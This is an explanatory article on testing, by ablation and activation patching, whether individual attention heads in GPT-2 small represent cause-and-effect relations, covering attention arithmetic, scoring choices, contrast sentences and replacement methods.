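# Do attention heads in GPT-2 small represent cause and effect? Testing claims about single heads by intervention

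## GPT-2 small, its attention heads, and two meanings of "causal"

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some English text, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Like most language models since, it is a transformer, a neural network in which small units called attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and researchers have spent years working out what individual heads do. Some have proposed that certain heads respond to the link between a cause and its effect in sentences such as "John had to pack because he is going to the airport". Testing such a proposal requires knowing what a head computes. It also requires care with the word "causal", which can refer to the link between the airport and the packing or to a head's influence on the model's output.

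*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, described four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-2 small is the smallest. It has 12 layers and works with vectors (lists of numbers) of length 768. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it takes in up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The paper gave its size as 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI later corrected the count to 124 million, but both figures are still used. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token position separately. Heads are usually labelled by layer and then by number, both counted from zero, so 10.0 is head 0 in layer 10. All the heads together have about 28 million parameters, less than a quarter of the model's total. Most of the rest are in the MLPs and the table of token vectors.

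GPT-2 small is a very weak model by the standards of 2026. Researchers keep using it because it takes very little computing power to run and because its heads are the most studied of any. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, disabled all 144 heads one at a time and ran the accompanying controls in 199 seconds on an ordinary processor with no graphics card. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the roles of 26 heads in a single grammatical task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a manual inspection of every head, though by a method it describes as a rough heuristic. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports interventions on GPT-2 small and on five models of the same design that a Stanford project trained from different random seeds.

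### One head at work on one sentence

Suppose the model is given "John had to pack because he is going to the" and must predict the next token. It first assigns each token a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum starts the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. By layer 10, ten earlier layers have added to the vector at "the", and it may hold information about the whole sentence so far.

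A head in layer 10 starts from these vectors, after a normalisation step has brought each of them to a standard scale. Write xᵢ for the normalised vector at position i. The head has three matrices, Q, K and V, each of which turns 768 numbers into 64. In lightly simplified notation, the computation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out begins with a query, a key and a value at every position:

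qᵢ = Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = K xᵢ,  vᵢ = V xᵢ

To find out how much the position "the" should draw on the position "pack", the head takes the dot product of the query at "the" with the key at "pack", multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. It divides the result by 8, the square root of 64, to keep the numbers in a workable range. It does the same for every other position that "the" may draw on, and a softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

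score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / 8

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

There are ten tokens up to and including "the". Suppose "pack" scores 3 and the other nine score 0. Then "pack" receives a weight of about 0.69 and each of the others about 0.03. Researchers would say the head attends from "the" to "pack".

The head then mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and a last matrix O turns the 64 numbers of the mixture back into 768:

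rᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ

outputᵢ = O rᵢ

The model adds this output to the residual stream at "the". The head can affect whether "airport" comes next only through this addition or through similar additions at earlier positions that later layers use.

Queries and keys determine where a head reads, while values and the matrix O determine what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat these as two separable operations. A head may put 0.69 of its attention on "pack" and still write something unrelated to airports, so attention weights are weak evidence about what a head does for the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and the predictions stayed the same, and others in which the heads with the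 highest attention weights mattered little.

### The layer as a sum over heads

Code for GPT-2 usually joins the 64-number mixtures from a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers. It then multiplies that vector by a single matrix, the output projection, to produce one update to the residual stream. In this form, it is not obvious that any part of the update belongs to a particular head.

Elhage and colleagues showed that it does. Cut the output projection into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one for each head, and call them O₀ to O₁₁. By the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication,

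update = O₀r₀ + O₁r₁ + … + O₁₁r₁₁

where r₀ to r₁₁ are the mixtures from the twelve heads at the same position. A miniature case makes the step visible. Let there be two heads that each produce one number, r₀ and r₁, and a projection with columns (a, c) and (b, d). The update is (a r₀ + b r₁, c r₀ + d r₁), which is the same as r₀(a, c) + r₁(b, d). Each head contributes its own number times its own column. (The formula leaves out biases, constant vectors that belong to no head.)

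Claims about what a single head contributes depend on this sum, which is exact. The heads within a layer all take the same input, so switching one off doesn't change the outputs of the other eleven. In the miniature case, the first entry of the update after the projection is a r₀ + b r₁, which mixes both heads. Code that isolates one head therefore has to do so before the projection or use that head's own block.

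The same additivity holds across layers. The final residual stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of every head and feed-forward network. But later layers compute their outputs nonlinearly from what earlier layers added, so a head in layer 8 can change what the heads in layer 10 attend to. A head therefore has a direct effect on the output and a total effect, which also includes its influence through later components. The sum shows what a head adds, but finding out how the rest of the model uses it requires an experiment.

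### Reading only backwards

A token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so A(i, j) is zero for all later positions. The rule exists because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position, and without the rule it could read that token directly from the input.

*Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (Lee, Lum and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 small with templates such as "John had to [ACTION] because he is going to the [LOCATION]" and "Mary went to the [LOCATION] so she wants to [ACTION]". "Because" and "so" are connectives, words that link two clauses. The effect comes first in the "because" template. Since a head can only attend backwards, it can link the two events only by attending from the cause to the effect. In the "so" template the cause comes first, and the head must attend from the effect to the cause. A head that attends from late content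 words to early ones would therefore appear to link cause and effect in both templates, even if it were insensitive to which event causes which.

The vector at "pack" is also the same whether John is going to the airport or has lost his flat, because a position receives no information from later words. When the model is predicting "airport", that word is not yet in the input, so a head can use "pack" to raise the score of "airport" but cannot compare the two words. A head can compare them only from the position of "airport" onwards, where the comparison can affect only the words that follow.

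### From the last vector to a prediction

After layer 11, the model normalises the residual stream once more and takes the dot product of the vector at the last position with a stored vector for each of the 50,257 tokens. Each result is that token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that GPT-2 uses the same table of token vectors for this step as for its input. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar scores. For example, in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, the ten highest scores for one vector all go to forms of "she" and "her".

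A softmax over the whole vocabulary turns logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its log-probability is

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σₛ exp(z(s))

where the sum runs over all tokens. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less confidence. In a copying task that Huang gave to GPT-2 small, the right answer had a mean log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44.

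The logit difference is the model's raw score for one candidate next token minus its score for another. If one subtracts two log-probabilities, the long sum cancels, and what remains is

z(a) − z(b) = log (p(a) / p(b))

A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two candidates. Wang and colleagues used it on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In their example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the mean difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability was only 49% because the model also gave probability to other words. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used 300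 similar prompts and counted a success only when the model produced the right name, which it did 79.7% of the time.

The choice between these measures affects what an experiment can find. Suppose a head raises the logits of all place names by the same amount after "going to the". The log-probability of "airport" goes up, but the logit difference between "airport" and "library" does not change. The logit difference is usually more informative for a claim about cause and effect, because it can compare a place that explains the packing with one that does not.

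The logit difference can also be divided into shares for each head, because it is a dot product with the final vector, which is a sum that includes each head's output. A head's share is the dot product of its output with the difference vector (the vector for "airport" minus the vector for "library"). The last normalisation divides everything by a scale that depends on the whole vector, so the shares add up properly only if we hold that scale fixed. Wang and colleagues left the scaling out when they measured how strongly heads wrote towards a name, after finding that approximate corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

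### Two meanings of "causal"

The title that Lee and colleagues chose, *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, contains the ambiguity in five words. In one sense "causal" describes what a sentence is about. John's trip to the airport brings about his packing, and this relation in meaning between two described events, one of which brings about the other, is a cause-and-effect relation. In the other sense the word describes an experiment on the model. When an experimenter alters a component and the output changes, that change is the component's intervention effect. (The model card for Hugging Face's *GPT-2* has yet another use, "causal language modeling", which refers only to the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones.)

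Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, an average, or its output on an unrelated input, then runs the rest of the model. Researchers mainly measure the effect as a change in the logit difference or in the log-probability of the right answer. If either falls, the head was contributing to it on that prompt.

Activation patching runs the model on one sentence but replaces a component's activity with its activity from a run on another sentence. The two sentences, called the clean and corrupted prompts, differ in one chosen respect, such as whether the place explains the action. The change in output indicates how much of that difference passes through the component.

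Intervening on a head can have a large effect even when the head's task involves no cause-and-effect relation. The clearest examples are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads. These late heads attend to a name earlier in the text and raise that name's score as the next token. In the sentence about Mary and John, they attend from the final "to" back to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 across such prompts, and write a vector that points towards "Mary" in the vocabulary. When Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, the logit difference dropped sharply. By the ordinary standard of intervention, these heads cause the model to answer "Mary". But the task only requires finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and repeating the other, so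 no event in the sentence has to cause another.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a component's activity closely tracks something but altering the component does not have the expected effect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". They also found a feature, a pattern of activity in the residual stream, that was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times stronger on failed prompts than on successful ones. Removing the feature should have raised accuracy if this wrong sense of "keys" was causing the failures. Accuracy on those 45 prompts instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was not what prevented the right answer. Similarly, a head could be more active in sentences with a cause-and-effect relation without helping the model process that relation.

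Head 10.0, one of the name movers, is also one of the three heads that Lee and colleagues single out as influential across most of their "because" and "so" templates. We can't tell from the size of this influence whether it comes from a sensitivity to cause and effect, from the copying that Wang and colleagues documented, or from something else.

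## Stating a claim about a head so that an experiment can refute it

Lee and colleagues claim that certain late heads of GPT-2 small focus on the meaning that links a cause to its effect. "Focus on" could mean only that the heads are more active in sentences about a cause and its effect. It could also mean that the heads compute whether one event explains the other, and that the model's prediction depends on the result. Evidence for the first reading doesn't establish the second, which is stronger, so an experimenter has to choose a reading before choosing a test.

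### How strong a claim is

Huang orders claims about heads from weak to strong: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific contribution and mechanistic role.

A correlation exists if something about the head varies with the cause-and-effect relation. For example, the head might attend more strongly from one event to another when one causes the other. Researchers can establish this by recording the model as it runs, but they can't tell from the recording whether the rest of the model uses the difference.

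Testing decodability requires a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the head's output. If the probe can separate sentences that contain the relation from sentences that don't, the output carries information from which the distinction can be recovered. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the distinction, such as word frequency, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well on noise. Later layers may also ignore the information. In an example of a model failing to use correct information, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer still identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

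*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer up to 27% of the time. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random features. A head that fails a probe test may also still affect the model's output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that changed the predicted count when patched, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

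*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what an intervention effect can show, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If changing the activity at some layer changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model. An effect of head 10.0 on "because" sentences has the same limits.

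To show that a head contributes specifically to cause and effect, an experiment has to show that the head matters more for cause-and-effect sentences than for other tasks, and that this difference is larger than it is for other heads. Huang's candidate heads for a copying task had a greater intervention effect than matched controls, but a larger run did not confirm their specificity, so Huang claimed only the effect. Claiming a mechanistic role requires describing what the head reads, what it writes and how later components use it. Wang and colleagues came close to doing this for the name mover heads.

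The claim that late heads focus on meaning is at least a claim of specific contribution, since a head that mattered equally for all sentences would not be focusing on anything. It is also a claim about what the heads contribute, and other contributions could produce the same results. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that a given set of tests cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, testing competing explanations of a head against each other requires sentences for which they imply different results.

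### What else the head might be doing

"Pack" and "airport" often appear together in English text, so a head could make "airport" more likely whenever "pack" occurs earlier, regardless of how the sentence relates the two. If so, its effect should persist under any rewording that keeps "pack", and it should weaken when the trip to the airport is the reason for an action that people rarely mention alongside airports.

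The head may also be responding to the word "because". Clauses that follow "because" differ on average from clauses that follow "but", and a head could make the same adjustment to the prediction after every "because". If so, the adjustment should disappear when the word is removed, and it should not depend on what John had to do.

Copying is a serious candidate explanation because head 10.0 copies names. A copying head makes words that are already in the text more likely. "John had to pack because he is going to the" mentions no place, so a copying head should show almost no preference between places, except for any that comes from similarity between the vectors for "pack" and "airport". If an earlier sentence mentions a wrong place, a copying head should favour that place.

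Lastly, the head may help with every prediction, perhaps by supplying information that many later components depend on. Removing it would then weaken the model's top answer in any kind of sentence.

### A set of sentences that separates the explanations

The following set is a constructed example, and its entries are predictions, not results. Each of the first six texts stops just before the place, and the two candidates for the next word are "airport" and "store". Going to the store is a poor reason to pack, but it is a plausible result of having to pack, since John may need boxes. It is also a plausible way of putting the packing off. For a text s, let

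L(s) = z(airport) − z(store)

be the logit difference at the last position, and let

c(s) = L(s) with the head intact − L(s) with the head ablated

be the head's contribution. If c(s) is positive, the head favours "airport". The table gives the word that the head should favour under each explanation. In the "because" column, "fixed" means the same shift in every text that contains the word, whichever way it goes. A head that helps everywhere should favour whatever the model as a whole prefers. The last text is about grammar, and there the candidates are "are" and "is".

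| What changes | Text | Cause and effect | Word association | Detects "because" | Copies | Helps everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | John had to pack because he is going to the | airport | airport | fixed | neither | model's choice |
| The connective | John had to pack but he is going to the | store or neither | airport | neither | neither | model's choice |
| Which event is the cause | Because John had to pack, he is going to the | store or neither | airport | fixed | neither | model's choice |
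| Association kept, cause removed | Mary hates to pack. John is busy because he is going to the | neither | airport | fixed | neither | model's choice |
| Cause kept, association weak | John had to leave his knife at home because he is going to the | airport | neither | fixed | neither | model's choice |
| Wrong place mentioned earlier | John lives above a store. He had to pack because he is going to the | airport | airport | fixed | store | model's choice |
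| No cause-and-effect relation | The keys on the table | neither | neither | neither | neither | are |

The sentence that begins with "Because" is the most useful one. Apart from a comma, it has the same words as the original and keeps the two events in the same order, but moving "because" to the front reverses which event causes the other. If the model distinguishes the two sentences but c(s) is the same for both, the head is not tracking their cause-and-effect relation, and the claim fails for this material.

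Mixed explanations are also possible. For example, a head might respond to the association between "pack" and "airport" only when "because" is present. Replacing "because" with "but" would not distinguish this head from a cause-and-effect head, since both should lose their preference for "airport". But the mixed head would still favour "airport" when "because" moves to the front, or when Mary does the packing.

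A head that helps everywhere is harder to detect. If the model gets all the "airport" and "store" sentences right, such a head produces the same signs as a head that tracks cause and effect. Only an unrelated task, such as the grammar sentence, distinguishes the two, so specificity needs its own test. The sentence pairs that Lee and colleagues used replace a fitting word with an unfitting one. This changes both the association and the cause-and-effect relation, so explanations based on either one predict the same result for those pairs.

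"Store" is a more common destination than "airport", and L(s) may be negative even for the original sentence. The preference cancels when one subtracts L(s) for one sentence from L(s) for another, but it distorts the score of a sentence taken alone. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer after the full text by its probability after a neutral stub such as "because". If both candidates are single tokens, comparing their corrected scores on a logarithmic scale comes to

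L(full text) − L(stub)

where the stub here could be "because he is going to the". The correction can reverse a verdict. Given "The bar closed because", the much larger GPT-3 assigned more probability to "it was crowded" than to "it was 3am", but after the correction the closing time won.

One sentence of each kind is only an illustration, since "pack" has its quirks. A real set would need many actions and places, and the score should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both members right. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, show why the scoring matters. They tested models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides, which GPT-2 cannot do. In one of their 30 pairs, Mr. Brown needs glasses more urgently than shoes and then heads either to the optician, which calls for "so",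 or to the shoe store, which calls for "but". The base version of BERT, a widely used model of this type, scored 73% on the sentences that needed a word like "but" and 27% on those that needed one like "so". Guessing would have got about a quarter of the pairs right, but BERT got none, because it kept choosing the same kind of connective for both members.

### Whether the model tells the sentences apart

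All of this assumes that GPT-2 small responds differently depending on whether the trip is the cause or the result of the packing. If L(s) is the same in both cases, there is no difference in the output to attribute to a head. A claim of decodability could still be true. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen-14B could identify which of two things causes the other in cases where the model's yes-or-no answers failed to express it, and that the probe was not simply following words such as "cause" and "affect". But a claim that a head helps the model get cause and effect right requires that the model get them right at least some of the time.

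The claim also needs a correct definition of which predictions are right. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traces GPT-2 small's handling of negation mainly to heads in layers 4 to 6. The paper scores the model by taking the log-probability of a word after an affirmative text and subtracting its log-probability after the negated one, and it counts a positive score as a failure. But "swim" should be less probable after "A fish cannot" than after "A fish can", so a correct prediction gives a positive score. The heads may well influence predictions after a negation, but by this measure a head that handles negation properly would look like a source of errors.

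The behavioural evidence on GPT-2 and connectives is mixed. In *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, Ko and Li (2020) gave the model the first clause of a line of dialogue and a connective, and let it write the rest. They then hid the connective and asked five annotators what kind of connective would fit. GPT-2's text matched the annotators' choice in 74.9% of cases where at least three of them agreed, and in 92.6% where all five did. GPT-2 did worse with the group of connectives that includes "because" and "so". The annotators saw that kind of relation in 75 of 121 such sentences, and in 29 others they thought "and" fitted better. Ko and Li do not give the size of this model, but the one they trained further on dialogue was GPT-2 medium, so the figures may overstate how well GPT-2 small does.

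*Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) tested the smallest GPT-2 on "because" alone. English speakers tend to continue "John scared Mary because" with a reason concerning John, and "John thanked Mary because" with a reason concerning Mary. Across 6,888 prompts built from 246 verbs, GPT-2's preference for "he" or "she" generally followed the human tendency, though it was at chance when the subject was a woman and the verb pointed to the subject. The reasons it went on to write were much weaker. People rated 1,000 of them, and only 32% averaged 4 or more out of 5 for being reasonable. Many were stock phrases. In the half of the prompts with a male subject, the model wrote "he was afraid of her" 521 times, including as the reason a man had fed a woman. We would expect this if part of the model responds to "because" with much the same continuation whatever the effect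 to be explained, which is a reason to take the "because" column of the table seriously.

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a choice between two causes or two effects, using questions from a standard set called COPA. It chose correctly 61.0% to 63.2% of the time, depending on the scoring, while a score that ignored the first clause reached 56.4%. They also reversed the questions, so that the same ending, such as "the bar closed", followed two different beginnings and how common an answer is could not affect the result. GPT-2 small still scored 63.2%, against 50% for guessing and 73.0% for the largest GPT-2. A model would get 63.2% if it had some basis for its answer on about a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Heads could therefore contribute to a real but small effect, though word association could account for all of it.

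The closest test to the contrast set is one that Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023) ran on GPT-2 small in *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*. They changed the connective and kept the content. In one story, Liz either aces or fails a test, then goes home and celebrates. They measured the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the verb "celebrated". With no connective, the verb's surprisal was on average 1.04 higher in the stories where it didn't fit. Putting "even so" before the last sentence should reverse the expectation, so that celebrating fits the failed test. The original gap disappeared, but the reversed gap was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. With "however", the reversed gap was 0.72 and significant.

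Cong and colleagues' figures imply that adding "however" raised the verb's surprisal by about 1.2 after a success and lowered it by about 0.55 after a failure, which together amount to a reversal of expectations. They conclude that "however" does not reverse expectations because it had no significant overall effect on surprisal, but the two shifts partly cancel in an overall comparison. So a connective can change which event GPT-2 small predicts while the content stays the same, and a head that tracked only word associations could not produce that change by itself. But a head that responds to "however" by making words of the opposite mood more likely could produce it without any sensitivity to cause and effect.

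Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, ran a stricter version of the test on 17 newer models, none of them a GPT-2. They replaced the key words with invented ones, which have no associations to exploit. A reader can infer from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables. The models were generally above chance on connectives like "because" but at chance on connectives like "although".

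None of these tests reverses which event is the cause. Hobbhahn and Lieberum did so in *Investigating causal understanding in LLMs* (2022), using pairs such as "I washed the car because my car got dirty" and "My car got dirty because I washed the car", and asking models which sentence had cause and effect the right way round. They had planned to examine the models' internals next, but dropped this because only the best version of GPT-3 consistently solved even their simplest problems, and its internals were not public. Smaller models may have failed partly because the task required answering a question by copying out a sentence. Comparing L(s) across the two orders of "because" avoids that difficulty, and for GPT-2 small this comparison should come before ablating any head.

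## Removing a head: what to replace it with, what to measure, what to compare

If GPT-2 small does respond differently to the two orders of "because", the next step is to ablate a head and measure how much of the difference disappears. The head's contribution c(s) is the drop in the logit difference when the head is ablated. Its value depends on what replaces the head's output and where the replacement happens. The conclusions one can draw from it also depend on the choice of score and on which other heads serve as a comparison.

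### What to put in the head's place

The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. To see what this removes, it helps to split a head's output on a sentence s into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does in a study of heads in reasoning models:

output(s) = μ + δ(s)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of sentences, and δ(s) is the deviation from that average on sentence s. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so it removes only the deviation.

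Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference between "airport" and "store" when the trip explains the packing, and 3 when the packing explains the trip. Under zero ablation, c(s) is 5 and 3, so the head seems to push strongly toward "airport" in both sentences. Under mean ablation, the replacement adds 4 to both, so c(s) is 1 and −1, and the head seems to push weakly in opposite directions. The gap between the two sentences is 2 either way, because any constant replacement cancels in the subtraction. This is a good reason to base a claim about cause and effect on the gap between matched sentences. The cancellation is exact only for the head's direct effect, with the final scaling held fixed, because later components respond nonlinearly to their input.

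In their work on names, Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant bias. They used the head's mean output instead. Their prompts all repeat one name, so a mean over those prompts would still carry the information that some name is a duplicate. To remove that information, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They did this separately for each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

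The same problem arises with "because". An average over sentences that all contain "because" includes any output the head produces after every "because", so mean ablation would leave that output in place. Removing it requires a reference set that also includes sentences with "but", "so" and "and". Running both versions would help identify a head that makes the same adjustment after every "because", since ablating it should have an effect only with the mixed set.

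Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence, drawn at random. The replacement is a vector that the head really produces, but it carries information about the wrong sentence. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information that later components need, and "spoofing", which gives them misleading information. Suppose a model relies on one component to choose between two answers. If the component's information disappears, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss of log 2, or about 0.69, measures the information that the component carried. If the component's output from the opposite case takes its place, the model puts all its probability on the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite and no longer measures that information.

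Zeros can also disrupt the later layers. In training, those layers always received the head's actual output, and a vector of zeros may be unlike anything they received. Huang, who used zeros throughout, lists this as a limitation of the study. A mean may also be unlike any actual output. For example, a head that always writes one of two opposite vectors can have a mean near zero, which it never writes.

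In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a geometric example to show how replacing only some coordinates of a vector can move it outside the range of natural activity. Suppose natural activity fills a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In experiments, they found that three common intervention methods cause such departures. They regard a departure as harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the model, and as a serious problem if it activates pathways that are idle in normal use.

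Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage. Write p(s) for the intact model's prediction on sentence s, p(s, a) for its prediction when the head's output is fixed at a, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Optimal ablation uses

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(p(s), p(s, a)) over all s

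No replacement that ignores the current sentence does less damage on average than a*, the best fixed replacement. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from fixed ones, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best of them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train the model.

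One comparison of the options used GPT-2 small and the task about names, removing each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. Its benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a copy of the sentence that has random distinct names.

| Replacement | Average damage (divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
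| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Output on a random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimised constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Output on the counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the mean. The constant carries no more information about the sentence than zeros or the mean do, so by Li and Janson's reasoning the extra damage they cause is all spoofing. If so, most of the damage from a typical zero ablation in this model has little to do with the information the component supplies. The choice of replacement also changes the ranking of components, and the ranking from zeros agrees least with the benchmark.

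Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. If "airport" is the right answer in every sentence of the set, the best constant may push towards "airport", and a head that supplies the whole preference will appear to supply none. "Airport" should therefore be the right answer in half the sentences and "store" in the other half. The divergence also has no sign, so a head counts as important whether it pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it, whereas c(s) keeps the direction. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, but choosing between "airport" and "store" is a simple one, so their argument is less reassuring here.

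The choice of replacement doesn't always matter this much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, lowered its score on a set of maths word problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, a difference within the variation between runs. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of either of two different groups of five heads reduced a model's score from about 60 to about 50. The paper then used zeros, partly because the means separated the groups so poorly. It also had a fair reason, that its prompts varied too much for a good reference set, but choosing a replacement because it separates the groups can also produce the separation. An experimenter should fix the replacement in advance, or report results for at least two.

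Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing a component's activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt, rather than with zeros or a mean. In their example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component affects the answer if the component helps the model recognise English, identify the landmark or recall a location, so the result does not show which of these the component does. Swapping in activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Ablation is therefore better for testing whether a head matters at all than for identifying what it contributes.

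### Where to make the replacement

Code that is meant to remove one head can easily remove something else. Let a layer have two heads that produce the single numbers 2 and 1. The output projection multiplies the first number by (1, 1) and the second by (0, 3), so the layer writes

2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 3) = (2, 5)

Removing the first head means setting its 2 to zero before the projection, which leaves (0, 3). Zeroing the first channel of the layer's finished output instead gives (0, 5), because the second channel still contains the 2 that the first head added. Similarly, zeroing the second channel to remove the second head gives (2, 0) instead of the correct (2, 2), because it also deletes part of the first head's contribution.

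In GPT-2 small, the faulty method zeroes 64 of the 768 output channels. The head being removed still writes to the other 704, and the other eleven heads in its layer lose whatever they wrote to those 64. Huang found the error while auditing an existing implementation. It is easy to make because the standard GPT-2 code returns a layer's attention output only after the projection has mixed the heads.

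Huang ran both methods on all 144 heads, using a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words and a full stop, then repeats the first three words, and the model has to supply the fourth. The heads' effects under the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, close to zero. The five most important heads under each method had no head in common. Two sets of five picked at random from 144 would also share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty method did no better than chance at finding the right heads. The two methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms), more than twice the average effect of a head under the correct method.

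Checking that the output changes won't reveal the mistake, because the faulty method changes the output too. Huang's code includes tests that do reveal it. They confirm that the intervention sets exactly one head's 64 numbers to zero at the projection's input and leaves all other numbers there unchanged, and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off.

Recent work generally intervenes at the projection's input, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which replaces a head's slice with a mean just before the projection. Some papers define a head's output as the 64 numbers that enter the projection, and others as the 768 numbers that the head's block of the projection produces. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that zeroing gives the same result under both definitions.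 The difference matters when the replacement is an optimised constant. Li and Janson optimise the 64 numbers, because a free choice of 768 could write in directions that the head cannot.

The experimenter also has to choose the token positions at which to replace the head's output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes ablating heads at every position, which also blocks any effect a head has through output at an earlier word that later layers use. For the packing sentence, this would include the head's output at "pack", which an intervention only at the final "the" would miss. Li and Janson do not replace the output at the padding token that they put before each text. The head's output there is the same for every sentence, and other heads may attend to that position when nothing else stands out, so changing it disturbs the model without removing any information.

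Finally, one can limit how removing a head affects later heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an ablation in two runs. The first run records every attention pattern in the intact model, and the second sets one head's output to zero while keeping all the other heads' patterns as recorded. Later heads then read from the same words as before, and only the content they pass on can change. If the claim were, for example, that head 8.0 helps a later head find the cause, freezing the patterns would hide that effect.

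### What to measure

Accuracy is often the least useful score, though the most natural one, because it can miss the effect of removing a head. In Huang's tests of 200 examples each, GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of additions with numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy on the additions cannot fall, so every head will appear irrelevant. Accuracy on the copying task falls only when an ablation makes another word more probable than the right one. If the probability of the right word drops from 0.9 to 0.5, accuracy does not change, but the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats.

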